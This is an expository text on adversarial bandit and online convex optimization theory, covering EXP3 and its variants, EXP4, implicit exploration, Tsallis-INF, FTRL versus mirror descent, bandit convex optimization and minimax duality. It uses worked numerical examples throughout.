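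For example, suppose there are 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and ε = 0.01. In 1,000 draws, the good arm averages 490 losses and an ordinary arm averages 500, but chance typically moves each count by about 16. The inequality in Auer and colleagues' proof shows that every learner's expected regret, averaged over such tables, is at least 58, so it must be at least 58 on at least one table.

When each arm has a fixed loss distribution, some learners have regret that grows only as ln T. Auer and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their bound because the good arm's advantage in their construction shrinks as the game gets longer.

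The lower bound also shows that bandit learners, unlike Hedge, cannot handle huge numbers of arms. With a million arms and 10,000 rounds, Hedge's regret bound is about 263, while a bandit learner could try at most 1% of the arms.

EXP3's bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor that grows as √(ln K). A rule based on Tsallis entropy instead of exponential weights removes this factor and achieves a pseudo-regret of order √(KT), according to MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024).

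### How expected regret hides bad runs

The EXP3 bound applies to regret averaged over the learner's random draws, and regret in a single game can be much higher. The proof replaces the best arm's estimated total loss with its mean, but in any one game the estimate may be far from that mean.

Suppose EXP3 plays 10,000 rounds with two arms and its tuned η of 0.0083. In the first half, arm 1 has a loss of 1/2 in every round and arm 2 has none. In the second half, arm 1 has no losses and arm 2 has a loss of 1 in every round. Arm 1 is better overall, with a total loss of 2,500 against arm 2's 5,000. Suppose also that just before halfway, arm 1's estimated loss is 1,200 and arm 2's is 0. EXP3 then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of drawing arm 1 in the next round.

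If the learner does not draw arm 1, arm 2's estimated loss reaches arm 1's about 1,200 rounds into the second half. The learner then switches to arm 1, and its total loss is about 1,300, well below that of the best arm. If the learner does draw arm 1, the loss of 1/2 adds about 10,900 to arm 1's estimated loss. Arm 2's estimated loss cannot grow by that much in the remaining 5,000 rounds, so the learner almost certainly never plays arm 1 again. It loses 1 in every round of the second half, and its regret is at least 2,500.

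A disaster in any one round is very unlikely, but the risk adds up over a whole game. *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2019) proves this for two-armed EXP3 with a learning rate proportional to 1/√T. For every sufficiently long game, there is a table on which the learner has some probability of never playing the best arm in the second half, and this probability does not shrink as T grows. When this happens, the regret is proportional to T. The variance of the regret across runs is therefore of order T², the worst possible order for bounded losses. The expected-regret bound still holds because large negative regret in other runs offsets these failures. A standard algorithm that achieves expected regret of order √(KT) has the same problem.

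Mixing in uniform draws helps, but Auer and colleagues calculated that with their version of EXP3 the variance could still be about T^(3/2), so the regret might be as large as T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds that is 1,000, compared with 100 for √T. They therefore designed EXP3.P, a variant that also adds a bonus to each arm's estimated reward. The bonus is larger for arms the learner is less likely to draw. The resulting regret bound holds with high probability, but the learner has to keep playing arms already known to be bad. With the settings that Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi recommend, it draws uniformly at random in about 5% of rounds when there are 10 arms and 10,000 rounds.

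### Implicit exploration

Neu (2015), in *Explore no more*, showed that a learner can have a high-probability guarantee without these forced draws. His algorithm, EXP3-IX, changes only the estimate:

ℓ̃ₜ(i) = ℓₜ(i)/(pₜ(i) + γ) if i = Aₜ, and ℓ̃ₜ(i) = 0 otherwise,

where γ is a small positive number. The technique is called implicit exploration. Kocák, Neu and colleagues (2014), in *Efficient learning by implicit exploration in bandit problems with side observations*, devised it for games in which drawing one arm reveals the losses of others. *Bandits on graphs and structures* (2026) describes it as "merely pretending to explore", since it leaves the drawing probabilities alone and biases the loss estimates instead.

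The new estimate is too low on average. The bias is slight for arms the learner plays often, but the average estimate for an arm played with probability γ is only half its true loss, so the learner is optimistic about arms it rarely plays. More importantly, no estimate can exceed 1/γ. With γ = η/2, which Neu recommends, the unlucky draw in the two-arm example would give a loss estimate of about 120 instead of 10,900.

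The proof has to show that an arm's estimated total loss L̃_T(i) is unlikely to be much larger than its true total loss. Neu first shows that ℓ̃ₜ(i) ≤ ln(1 + 2γℓ̂ₜ(i))/(2γ), where ℓ̂ₜ(i) is the unbiased estimate. It follows that

E[exp(2γℓ̃ₜ(i))] ≤ 1 + 2γℓₜ(i) ≤ exp(2γℓₜ(i)).

Applying this round by round shows that exp(2γ(L̃_T(i) − L_T(i))) has a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with a mean of at most 1 exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Adding up these probabilities over the K arms shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm satisfies

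L̃_T(i) − L_T(i) ≤ ln(K/δ)/(2γ).

The bias also has a cost. The sum Σⱼ pₜ(j)ℓ̃ₜ(j) now falls short of the learner's actual loss by γ Σⱼ ℓ̃ₜ(j), which averages at most γK per round. Putting these facts into the second-order inequality, with η = 2γ = √(2 ln K / (KT)), Neu proves that with probability at least 1 − δ,

Regret ≤ 2√(2KT ln K) + (√(2KT / ln K) + 1) ln(2/δ).

For 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence, this bound is about 2,920. That is more than four times the bound on EXP3's expected regret, but it limits the regret in a single game with 99% probability. Because η and γ do not depend on δ, the bound holds for every confidence level with the same η and γ. Integrating over these levels therefore bounds the expected hindsight regret, even against an adaptive opponent, for which the proof for EXP3 bounded only the pseudo-regret.

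Neu also compared the algorithms on a simulated problem with 10 arms and a million rounds. One arm was the best for the first half, with a mean loss of 0.4. Another arm's mean loss then dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, so that it eventually had the lower total loss. He ran each algorithm 50 times at each of many learning rates. EXP3-IX had much lower regret than EXP3.P, and it adapted to the change over a wider range of learning rates than EXP3 did. In several of his experiments, EXP3-IX drew every arm roughly √T times, although the algorithm doesn't require this. Neu left open whether a near-optimal learner must explore that much.

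### Competing with policies

A website that knows something about each visitor should aim to do better than the single best advertisement overall. It can measure its performance against a set of N policies. In every round, each policy uses whatever information it has to recommend a probability distribution over the arms. The benchmark is the policy with the lowest total expected loss.

Auer and colleagues' algorithm for this problem, EXP4, keeps a weight for each policy and draws an arm from the weighted average of the policies' probability distributions over arms. It estimates the arms' losses by importance weighting, as in EXP3. It then assigns each policy the estimated loss of the drawn arm times the probability the policy gave that arm, and updates the weights exponentially. A single observed loss therefore gives information about every policy that might have chosen the same arm.

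The learner's pseudo-regret relative to the best policy is at most √(2TK ln N). The proof is nearly the same as for EXP3. A policy's estimated loss is an average of the arms' estimated losses, and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. The squared term therefore still contributes at most K per round, and the bound depends on the number of policies only through ln N. For N = 1,000 policies, K = 10 arms and T = 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 1,175. Running EXP3 with the policies as arms would give a bound of about 11,750, which is useless because no learner can lose more than 10,000.

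There can be a huge number of policies. With 20 types of visitor and 10 advertisements, there are 10²⁰ ways to assign an advertisement to each type. EXP4's bound over 10,000 rounds is still only about 3,035, but EXP4 has to store and update a weight for every policy, which is impossible here. The website can instead run a separate copy of EXP3 for each type of visitor, which takes only 200 weights and has exactly the same bound. For less structured sets of policies, there may be no such shortcut.

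A policy can also be a fixed schedule of arms. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, at most about e⁵⁷ schedules switch arms no more than five times. EXP4's regret bound against the best of them is about 3,370. Auer and colleagues achieve a bound of similar order with EXP3.S, which needs only one weight per arm. After each round, it gives every arm a small share of the total weight, so an arm can recover quickly when it starts to do well.

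Later work found that EXP4 is close to optimal when there are many policies. Seldin and Lugosi proved a lower bound of order √(KT ln N / ln K) in 2016 for a case with exponentially many policies. If there are fewer policies than arms, a learner can do better by treating the policies as arms and using an optimal bandit algorithm, which gives regret of order √(NT). The problem is also easier when the policies give similar advice. Eldowa and colleagues prove a bound for EXP4 that replaces K with a measure of how much the policies' recommendations differ, so the part of the bound that grows with T shrinks towards zero as the recommendations converge.

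### Infinite policy classes

If there are infinitely many policies, ln N is infinite and the EXP4 bound gives no guarantee. If the policies can be listed in a sequence, the learner can give them unequal prior weights π, and ln(1/π) replaces ln N in the bound, as with Hedge. This does not work for a class with a continuous parameter, because almost every policy would have zero weight.

For some very simple classes of this kind, no learner can guarantee low regret. Suppose the learner sees a context between 0 and 1 in each round and chooses between two arms. Each policy has a threshold and plays arm 1 if the context is below it and arm 2 otherwise. The opponent starts with the whole interval of thresholds. In each round, it presents the midpoint of the current interval as the context and tosses a coin to decide which arm has a loss of 1. It then keeps the half of the interval whose thresholds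 chose the other arm. After T rounds, some thresholds have never incurred a loss, but any learner has an expected loss of T/2, even if it sees the losses of both arms.

The learner does not know the contexts in advance. On any list of 10,000 contexts, the thresholds produce at most 10,001 different sequences of choices. A learner that had the list beforehand could run EXP4 with one policy for each sequence, and its bound would be about 607. In the opponent's construction, the list would also reveal the coin tosses, because each context shows which half of the interval the opponent kept.

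One remedy is to assume that the contexts and losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a two-arm algorithm for this case. It first plays at random while it collects contexts. Then it picks one policy for each pattern of choices that the class produces on those contexts, and runs a high-probability version of EXP4 on the selected policies. Its regret is of order √(T d ln(T/d)), where d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of contexts on which the policies can produce every possible pattern of choices. For thresholds, d is 1 because no threshold plays arm 2 on the lower of two contexts and arm 1 on the higher.

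A continuum of arms, such as all prices between 0 and 1, causes a similar problem because K is infinite. Eldowa and colleagues describe work by Krishnamurthy and others (2020) that changes the benchmark instead of making assumptions about the losses. This work replaces each policy's recommended price with a random price near it, and the learner competes with these blurred policies. EXP4 then has regret of order √(κT ln N), where κ is the highest density that the blurring gives to any price. If the blurring spreads each price evenly over an interval of width 0.1, κ is 10, and the bound is of the same order as for 10 separate arms.

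## What do follow-the-regularized-leader and mirror descent share?

Blurring makes a continuum of prices manageable by weakening the benchmark, while online convex optimization keeps the benchmark and assumes that the losses are convex. In each round, the learner chooses a point xₜ in a convex set V, the opponent reveals a convex function fₜ, and the learner incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ). The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed point u in V. In one of Orabona's examples, the learner forecasts a share's opening price each day as a weighted sum of the last d opening prices. The point is the list of d weights, and the loss is a convex function of the forecast error. Orabona traces the framework to Gordon (1999) and its name to Zinkevich (2003).

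Choosing among K arms with full information is the special case of online convex optimization in which V is the set of probability distributions over the arms. Hedge, which solves this case, belongs to two families of algorithms, follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) and mirror descent. Both use a regularizer, a convex function that keeps the learner's choice from moving too fast, and have essentially the same regret bound. Changing the regularizer turns Hedge into gradient descent, or into a bandit algorithm whose bound lacks EXP3's factor of √(ln K).

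### Linear losses are the hardest

A convex function never falls below its tangents. If gₜ is the gradient of fₜ at the learner's point xₜ, then for every u in V,

fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩,

where ⟨g, x⟩ = Σᵢ gᵢxᵢ is the inner product. The right-hand side is the learner's regret in round t if the loss were the linear function ⟨gₜ, x⟩. A learner that guarantees low regret on linear losses can therefore handle any convex losses by replacing each with its tangent. If the function has a corner at xₜ, as |x − y| has at x = y, any line that touches it there and stays below it elsewhere will do.

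Curvature in the losses can make the problem easier. In the guessing game with squared loss, regret grew only as ln T, but with linear losses no learner can do better than order √T. Suppose V is the interval from −1 to 1 and a coin toss makes each round's loss either x or −x. Every learner has an expected total loss of 0. The better of the two endpoints has a total loss of minus the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and that difference averages about 0.8√T. Every learner's expected regret is therefore about 0.8√T, or about 80 over 10,000 rounds.

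### Adding a regularizer

Follow-the-leader, which did well in the guessing game, can fail on linear losses. In Orabona's example, V is again the interval from −1 to 1. The first loss is −x/2, and after that the losses alternate between x and −x. After round 1, the past losses add up to −x/2, so the leader is 1, and the next loss at that point is 1. The total is then x/2, so the leader moves to −1, where the next loss is again 1. A learner that starts at 0 loses 9,999 over 10,000 rounds, while staying at 0 would have given a total loss of 0. Follow-the-leader fails here because a small change in the total moves the leader from one end of the interval to the other, whereas in the guessing game the leader moved slowly.

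FTRL adds a regularizer F to the past losses before it minimizes. If Gₜ is the sum of the first t gradients, the next choice is

xₜ₊₁ = the point x in V that minimizes η⟨Gₜ, x⟩ + F(x).

Follow-the-leader is again the limit as the learning rate η grows. With F(x) = x²/2, the learner in the example plays −ηGₜ, or the nearest endpoint if −ηGₜ is outside the interval. Because Gₜ alternates between −1/2 and 1/2, the choices alternate between η/2 and −η/2. If η = 0.01, the learner loses 0.005 per round, for a total of about 50.

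### Convex conjugates and Bregman divergences

A convex function can be described by its slopes instead of its points. The convex conjugate of F is

F*(y) = max over x of (⟨x, y⟩ − F(x)).

In one dimension, F*(y) is the greatest amount by which the line through the origin with slope y exceeds F. Suppose F(x) = x²/2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and F is infinite elsewhere, so the maximum is always in the interval. For a slope of 0.6, the best x is 0.6 and F* is 0.18. For a slope of 3, the best x is the endpoint 1 and F* is 2.5. In general, F*(y) is y²/2 if y is between −1 and 1, and |y| − 1/2 otherwise.

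The derivative of this F* is 0.6 at y = 0.6 and 1 at y = 3, which in both cases is the maximizing x. To see why this holds in general, suppose x attains the maximum at y. At any other slope z, F*(z) is at least ⟨x, z⟩ − F(x), because x is one of the candidates. As a function of z, this lower bound is a line that touches F* at y and never rises above it, so the gradient of F* at y must be the line's slope, x.

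FTRL is a problem of exactly this form. Minimizing η⟨Gₜ, x⟩ + F(x) is the same as maximizing ⟨x, −ηGₜ⟩ − F(x), so

xₜ₊₁ = ∇F*(−ηGₜ),

where F is infinite outside V. A learner that uses linear losses therefore needs to store only the running total Gₜ. The gradient of F* turns that total into a choice.

The Bregman divergence measures how far F has risen above its tangent at z by the time it reaches x:

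D(x, z) = F(x) − F(z) − ⟨∇F(z), x − z⟩.

For F(x) = x²/2, the Bregman divergence is half the squared distance, (x − z)²/2. For F(x) = x ln x, it is x ln(x/z) − x + z, which is not symmetric. It equals 0.19 when x = 1 and z = 0.5, but 0.15 when the two are swapped. Summing it over the entries of two probability distributions gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Mirror descent

Online gradient descent subtracts η times the latest gradient from the current point, then projects the result onto V by moving to the nearest point in the set. An equivalent description is that the next point minimizes η⟨gₜ, x⟩ plus half the squared distance from x to xₜ. Mirror descent replaces that half squared distance with a Bregman divergence:

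xₜ₊₁ = the point x in V that minimizes η⟨gₜ, x⟩ + D(x, xₜ).

Under mild conditions on F, the learner can compute this in four steps:

1. Map the current point to its slope, ∇F(xₜ).
2. Subtract ηgₜ from the slope.
3. Find the point whose slope under F is the result.
4. If that point lies outside V, move to the point of V with the smallest divergence from it. This is called a Bregman projection.

The slopes are known as dual coordinates, and mirror descent is named for the map to them and back. The mapping makes sense because points and gradients have different units. If x is a distance in metres, a gradient is a loss per metre, so subtracting the gradient from x mixes different kinds of quantity. Gradient descent relies on the learning rate η to convert between them. Orabona calculates that a learner who switches from metres to kilometres without adjusting η multiplies its effective learning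 rate by a million.

For arms, F can be the negative entropy Σᵢ p(i) ln p(i), whose slope for arm i at pₜ is ln pₜ(i) + 1. Mirror descent subtracts ηℓₜ(i) from this slope and maps back, which gives pₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)). The Bregman projection then rescales these numbers to sum to one, and the result is Hedge's round-by-round update. FTRL with the same regularizer gives Hedge's formula in terms of total losses, and the two methods produce identical choices.

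The two methods agree more generally if η is constant, the learner starts at the minimizer of F, and the projection discards no information at the edge of V. The last condition holds when V is the whole space or when F becomes infinitely steep at the edge of V, as negative entropy does when a probability approaches 0.

With a squared-distance regularizer on an interval, the two methods can behave very differently. Suppose the loss is −x for 1,000 rounds and then x for 1,000 rounds, on the interval from −1 to 1 with η = 0.01. Both methods reach the endpoint 1 after 100 rounds. Mirror descent stores only its current point, so it starts moving back as soon as the losses change and reaches −1 within 200 rounds. FTRL has accumulated a gradient sum of −1,000 by then, so it stays at 1 for another 900 rounds. Its total loss is about 0, which matches the best fixed point, while mirror descent's is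 about −1,750.

When the losses are noisy but one endpoint is clearly best on average, FTRL's longer memory lets it eventually settle there, whereas mirror descent with a fixed η keeps moving away and coming back.

The two also differ when the learning rate changes. Mirror descent weights each gradient by the learning rate at the time it arrived, while FTRL weights all past gradients equally and strengthens the regularizer over time. With a falling learning rate, the FTRL bound for Hedge remains informative, but Orabona notes that the standard mirror descent bound becomes vacuous because the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a point near the edge of the simplex can be arbitrarily large.

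### A regret bound for every regularizer

The proof for FTRL generalizes the one for Hedge, with F* as the potential. Let θₜ = −ηGₜ, so that xₜ = ∇F*(θₜ₋₁), and let Sₜ be the Bregman divergence of F* between θₜ and θₜ₋₁. By the definition of that divergence,

F*(θₜ) = F*(θₜ₋₁) − η⟨gₜ, xₜ⟩ + Sₜ.

The potential starts at F*(0), which is −min F. Adding up the rounds gives

F*(θ_T) = −min F − η Σₜ ⟨gₜ, xₜ⟩ + Σₜ Sₜ.

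Any competitor u also provides a lower bound on the final potential, because F* is a maximum over all points:

F*(θ_T) ≥ −η Σₜ ⟨gₜ, u⟩ − F(u).

Combining the two and dividing by η yields

Σₜ ⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ ≤ (F(u) − min F)/η + (1/η) Σₜ Sₜ.

The first term, the regret from pulling the learner away from its starting point, is at most the range of F over V, divided by η. The second term measures how much the learner's choice moves in response to each loss. Zimmert and Lattimore (2019) call it the algorithm's stability in *Connections Between Mirror Descent, Thompson Sampling and the Information Ratio*. For small steps, Sₜ is about η²/2 times the squared gradient times the curvature of F*, which is low where F curves sharply. A sharply curved regularizer therefore makes the choices stable, but it usually also has a larger range.

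Mirror descent has a bound of the same form, with D(u, x₁) in place of F(u) − min F. If x₁ minimizes F over V, this divergence is no larger than the term it replaces.

### Gradient descent and Hedge

Let F(x) be half the squared length of x. Its conjugate has a curvature of at most 1, so Sₜ is at most η²/2 times the squared length of gₜ. If every point of V lies within R of the origin and no gradient is longer than L, the regret is at most

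R²/(2η) + ηL²T/2.

Setting η = R/(L√T) makes this bound RL√T. In the alternating example, R and L are both 1, so the bound over 10,000 rounds is 100, and the learner lost about 50.

For online gradient descent itself, there is an even shorter proof. Projecting onto V never takes the learner further from a point u in V, so

‖xₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖xₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, xₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖².

Summing over the rounds cancels the intermediate distances and leaves the same bound, with the distance from x₁ to u in place of R. The number of dimensions does not appear in the bound, so the share-price forecaster could use 10 past prices or 1,000, provided the weights and gradients stay bounded.

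Squared length is a poor regularizer, though, when the learner chooses among K arms. With losses between 0 and 1, a gradient can be as long as √K, and the regret bound over T rounds is √((K − 1)T) if the learner starts from the uniform distribution. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 300, compared with 107 for Hedge. For a million arms, it is about 100,000, which is useless because regret over 10,000 rounds can't exceed 10,000.

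Negative entropy has a range of only ln K. Its conjugate is ln Σᵢ exp(yᵢ), whose gradient is Hedge's formula, and Sₜ works out to

Sₜ = ln Σᵢ pₜ(i) exp(−ηℓₜ(i)) + η Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓₜ(i).

Hoeffding's lemma bounds this quantity by η²/8, so the general bound becomes (ln K)/η + ηT/8, as in the original proof. Sₜ/η is also the difference between Hedge's expected loss and its mix loss, so the mixability gap and the stability term are the same quantity.

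### Removing the logarithm from EXP3's bound

EXP3 is FTRL with negative entropy as the regularizer and importance-weighted loss estimates in place of the real losses. Those estimates can be very large for arms the learner rarely plays, so the regularizer needs to be sharply curved where probabilities are small. With negative entropy, the stability term in round t is at most (η/2) Σᵢ pₜ(i)ℓ̂ₜ(i)², whose expectation is at most ηK/2.

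Tsallis entropy is a family of alternatives to ordinary entropy with an adjustable power. With a power of 1/2, the regularizer is

F(p) = −2 Σᵢ √p(i).

The regularizer F ranges from −2√K at the uniform distribution to −2 when one arm has all the probability. Its curvature in the direction of arm i is p(i)^(−3/2)/2, compared with 1/p(i) for negative entropy. The stability term is therefore at most η Σᵢ pₜ(i)^(3/2) ℓ̂ₜ(i)². Evaluating the curvature at pₜ is enough because the loss estimates are never negative, so before rescaling they can only lower an arm's probability, and F curves more sharply at lower probabilities.

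Since the squared estimate averages ℓₜ(i)²/pₜ(i), the average stability term is at most

η Σᵢ √pₜ(i) ≤ η√K.

| Regularizer | Range | Average stability term per round | Regret bound with the best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | ln K | ηK/2 | √(2KT ln K) |
| Tsallis entropy, power 1/2 | at most 2√K | η√K | √(8KT) |

Tsallis entropy has a much larger range when there are many arms, but its smaller stability term more than offsets this. The bound depends on the product of the range and the stability term, which is proportional to K ln K in the first row and to K in the second, so the logarithm disappears. The constant is worse, however, so the new bound is smaller than EXP3's only with at least 55 arms.

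The algorithm, called Tsallis-INF, plays arm i with probability 1/(ηL̂(i) + c)², where L̂(i) is the arm's estimated total loss and c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Newton's method finds c in a few steps. The probability of a bad arm now falls with the square of its estimated loss instead of exponentially. Just before halfway in the earlier two-arm example, EXP3 had a 1 in 22,000 chance of drawing arm 1. Tsallis-INF, with its own tuned η of 0.014, would have a chance of about 1 in 320.

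Zimmert and Lattimore also improved the constant. Instead of dividing the observed loss by its probability, they first subtract 1/2, then divide, and then add the 1/2 back to every arm's estimate. The result is still correct on average. Since a loss between 0 and 1 is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2, the worst-case squared term shrinks by a factor of four, and the leading term of the bound halves. The shift can make an estimate negative, so the learner omits it for arms with a probability below η². The resulting bound is

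√(2KT) + 48K.

For 10 arms and a million rounds, this bound is about 4,950, compared with 6,790 for EXP3 and 8,940 for the unshifted version. The second term matters more in shorter games, and over 10,000 rounds the bound is 927, larger than EXP3's 679. In a simulation with five arms, one with an average loss of 0.45 and the others with 0.55, the shift roughly halved the regret. Zimmert and Lattimore looked for such an improvement because Bayesian analyses of the same problem, based on the minimax theorem, kept giving bounds half as large.

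### One tuning for random and adversarial losses

An algorithm built for the worst case may do poorly when each arm has a fixed loss distribution. Specialized algorithms for that setting have regret of order Σᵢ (ln T)/Δᵢ, where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i's mean loss and the best arm's, and the sum is over the other arms. In 2012, Bubeck and Slivkins asked whether a single algorithm could be optimal both in that setting and in the worst case, without being given the setting as an input.

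Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, showed that it can, at least for pseudo-regret. They use Tsallis entropy with power 1/2 and a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, so the learner does not need to know T either. Against any opponent, the pseudo-regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1. If the losses are random and one arm is strictly best, it is also at most

Σᵢ (4 ln T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 ln T + 1/Δ_min + √K + 8,

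where Δ_min is the smallest gap. With 10 arms and gaps of 0.2, the second bound is about 3,100 for a million rounds and 3,950 for a hundred million. The worst-case bound grows from about 12,650 to 126,500.

The probability formula suggests why the power 1/2 works. After t rounds, a bad arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δᵢt. With η proportional to 1/√t, the learner plays the bad arm with probability of order 1/(Δᵢ²t). Over T rounds this adds up to about (ln T)/Δᵢ² plays, each of which adds Δᵢ to the regret, for a total of (ln T)/Δᵢ. Playing the arm much less often would leave the learner too likely to misidentify the best arm. Zimmert and Seldin found that other powers match this rate only with a different regularizer for each arm, tuned to the unknown gaps.

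That calculation treats the estimated losses as accurate, but at these low probabilities their random error is as large as the gap itself. The proof avoids estimating the gaps. Let R be the regret. With random losses, R is the sum over rounds and bad arms of Δᵢpₜ(i). The FTRL analysis also bounds R by a sum of terms of the form c√(pₜ(i)/t), for some constant c, apart from smaller terms. Writing R as 2R − R and using the upper bound for 2R gives

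R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ (2c√(pₜ(i)/t) − Δᵢpₜ(i)).

Each term is at most c²/(Δᵢt) for any pₜ(i), and summing over the rounds gives c²(ln T)/Δᵢ to leading order. A large probability of playing a bad arm raises the regret faster than it raises the bound, so the probabilities cannot stay large for long.

The same argument applies when an opponent alters the random losses. If the largest change to any arm in each round, summed over all rounds, is at most C, the logarithmic bound rises by at most 2C. Zimmert and Seldin's proof requires a unique best arm, although their experiments suggest that the algorithm doesn't. When the arms' mean losses are close to 1/2, using shifted loss estimates brings the leading term of the bound for random losses within a factor of 2 of the best achievable.

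The restriction to pseudo-regret is unavoidable. Auer and Chiang had already proved that an algorithm with the optimal bound for random losses cannot also have either an optimal high-probability bound against an adversary or optimal expected regret against adaptive opponents.

### Convex losses with bandit feedback

In bandit convex optimization, the learner sees only the number fₜ(xₜ), sometimes with added noise, and not the gradient. A shop testing prices has the same problem, because it learns how much profit one price brought in but not whether a slightly higher price would have done better. If the loss function is the same in every round, a learner with low regret also solves an ordinary optimization problem. By convexity, the average of the points it tried over T rounds has an excess loss of at most the regret divided by T.

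One approach is to estimate the gradient from a single observation. In one dimension, a learner at x can toss a coin and play either x + δ or x − δ. It divides the observed loss by δ and gives the result a plus sign in the first case and a minus sign in the second. On average, this estimate is

(fₜ(x + δ) − fₜ(x − δ))/(2δ),

the slope at x of a smoothed version of the loss, averaged over the interval from x − δ to x + δ. The learner can pass the estimate to online gradient descent. For losses between 0 and 1, the estimates can be as large as 1/δ, which gives a regret of order √T/δ on the smoothed losses. If the losses have bounded slopes, smoothing them and playing slightly off-centre costs another δ or so per round. Choosing δ = T^(−1/4) balances the two costs and gives a regret of order T^(3/4).

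In EXP3, a small probability cancelled one factor of each large squared estimate. That doesn't happen here, because the learner makes a large estimate in every round. Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan introduced the method for d dimensions in 2005, with regret of order √d · T^(3/4).

In 2015, Bubeck, Dekel, Koren and Peres proved that regret of order √T is possible in one dimension, up to logarithmic factors. Their argument also rests on the minimax theorem, and it shows that a suitable learner exists without constructing one. Lattimore used a similar argument in 2020 to prove a bound of order d^2.5 · √T in d dimensions, again up to logarithms. In 2024, Fokkema, van der Hoeven, Lattimore and Mayo gave a computationally efficient algorithm with a bound of order d^3.5 · √T. Even linear losses force regret of order √T, so these bounds can be improved substantially only in their dependence on d.

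Because of that dependence, in 10 dimensions and with constants and logarithms ignored, the 2020 bound is smaller than the 2005 bound only after a hundred million rounds, and the 2024 algorithm's bound only after a trillion. In the December 2024 draft of *Bandit Convex Optimisation*, Lattimore described convex bandit algorithms as "not quite ready for the big stage yet", because the simple ones converge slowly and the complicated ones are hard to implement and tune.

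## Why does worst-case regret equal Bayesian regret under the worst prior?

The proofs that √T regret is possible for convex bandits, without saying how, rest on an identity between the worst-case and Bayesian measures of a learner. Let a prior be a probability distribution over whole tables of losses, and let a learner's Bayesian regret be its hindsight regret averaged over tables drawn from that prior. Then

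min over learners of max over tables of E[Regret] = max over priors of min over learners of Bayesian regret.

The left-hand side is the minimax regret. On the right-hand side, the opponent first announces a prior, and the learner replies with the best algorithm for it. Statisticians call a prior "least favourable" if it attains the maximum. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) proved the identity for online convex optimization in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*.

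An average never exceeds a maximum, so a learner whose expected regret is at most R on every table also has Bayesian regret of at most R under every prior. Bayesian regret under the worst prior therefore can't exceed worst-case regret. Auer and colleagues used this inequality to prove their lower bound for bandits, choosing a prior under which every learner does badly. It is harder to show that some prior makes the two quantities equal, so that knowing the prior gives the learner no advantage.

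### From zero-sum games to regret

Suppose for now that every loss is 0 or 1. There are then finitely many tables and finitely many deterministic learners, so we can write a matrix with a row for each learner, a column for each table and the resulting regret in each cell. The learner picks a row to minimize regret, and the opponent picks a column to maximize it.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers games of this kind. If both players may randomize, neither loses anything by having to announce its distribution first. A distribution over columns is a prior over tables, and a distribution over rows is a randomized learner, so the identity follows at once. (The learners in earlier sections make a fresh random draw in each round instead of picking a deterministic algorithm at the start, but Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that the two kinds of randomizing are equivalent.)

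The identity is false if the learner can't randomize. In the earlier single-round game with two arms, a deterministic learner can have a regret of 1, but if the opponent has to announce a prior first, the learner can keep its average regret to at most 1/2.

When there are infinitely many strategies, the theorem also needs some form of compactness, which roughly means that a sequence of better and better strategies cannot run off to infinity. Suppose two players each name a whole number and the larger wins. Even though both may randomize, whoever announces a distribution first almost certainly loses, because the other can name a number larger than nearly everything the distribution might produce.

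Abernethy and colleagues assume that the learner chooses from a compact convex set and that the losses are bounded, continuous and convex in the learner's choice. If the learner may randomize, they don't need the losses to be convex. Their proof works backwards from the last round:

1. The opponent picks the last loss after seeing the learner's last choice. Letting it pick a distribution over losses instead changes nothing, because the best distribution puts all its weight on the worst loss.
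2. By the minimax theorem, the opponent can just as well announce this distribution before the learner chooses.
3. The learner's last choice affects only its own loss in that round, so its best reply is to minimize the expected loss under the announced distribution.
4. The same three steps apply to the round before, and so on back to round 1.

By the end, the opponent has announced a distribution for each round given the outcomes of earlier rounds, and together these make up a prior over sequences. For K arms, the minimax regret is therefore

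max over priors of E[Σₜ (lowest expected loss of any arm in round t, given the past) − minᵢ Σₜ ℓₜ(i)].

The opponent in the original game could respond to the learner's previous choices, but the prior does not depend on those choices. With full information, an adaptive opponent therefore gains nothing over an oblivious one.

Step 3 fails with bandit feedback, because the learner's choice also determines what it sees. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, instead exchange the order in which the players choose their whole strategies. They treat a randomized learner as a mixture of deterministic ones, prove that the set of mixtures is compact and apply Maurice Sion's generalization of von Neumann's theorem. The resulting theorem covers oblivious opponents and requires only that the number of arms be finite. It holds whatever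 the learner observes after each choice, and the opponent needs only priors that put all their weight on finitely many tables.

### Two arms and a fair coin

Consider a full-information game with two arms where, in each round, one arm has a loss of 1 and the other has a loss of 0. Under the least favourable prior, a fair coin tossed in every round decides which arm has the loss of 1.

Under this prior, every learner has an expected total loss of T/2, because earlier tosses don't help predict the next one. The two arms' total losses add up to T, so the better arm's total is below T/2 by half the difference between them. That difference is the distance from zero of a random walk after T steps of +1 or −1. Every learner's Bayesian regret is therefore half the walk's expected distance from zero.

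After one step, the distance is always 1, so the regret is 1/2. After three steps, the distance is 3 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4, for an average of 1.5 and a regret of 3/4. For large T, the expected distance is about √(2T/π), so the regret is about √(T/(2π)). Over 10,000 rounds that is about 40, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 59 for two arms.

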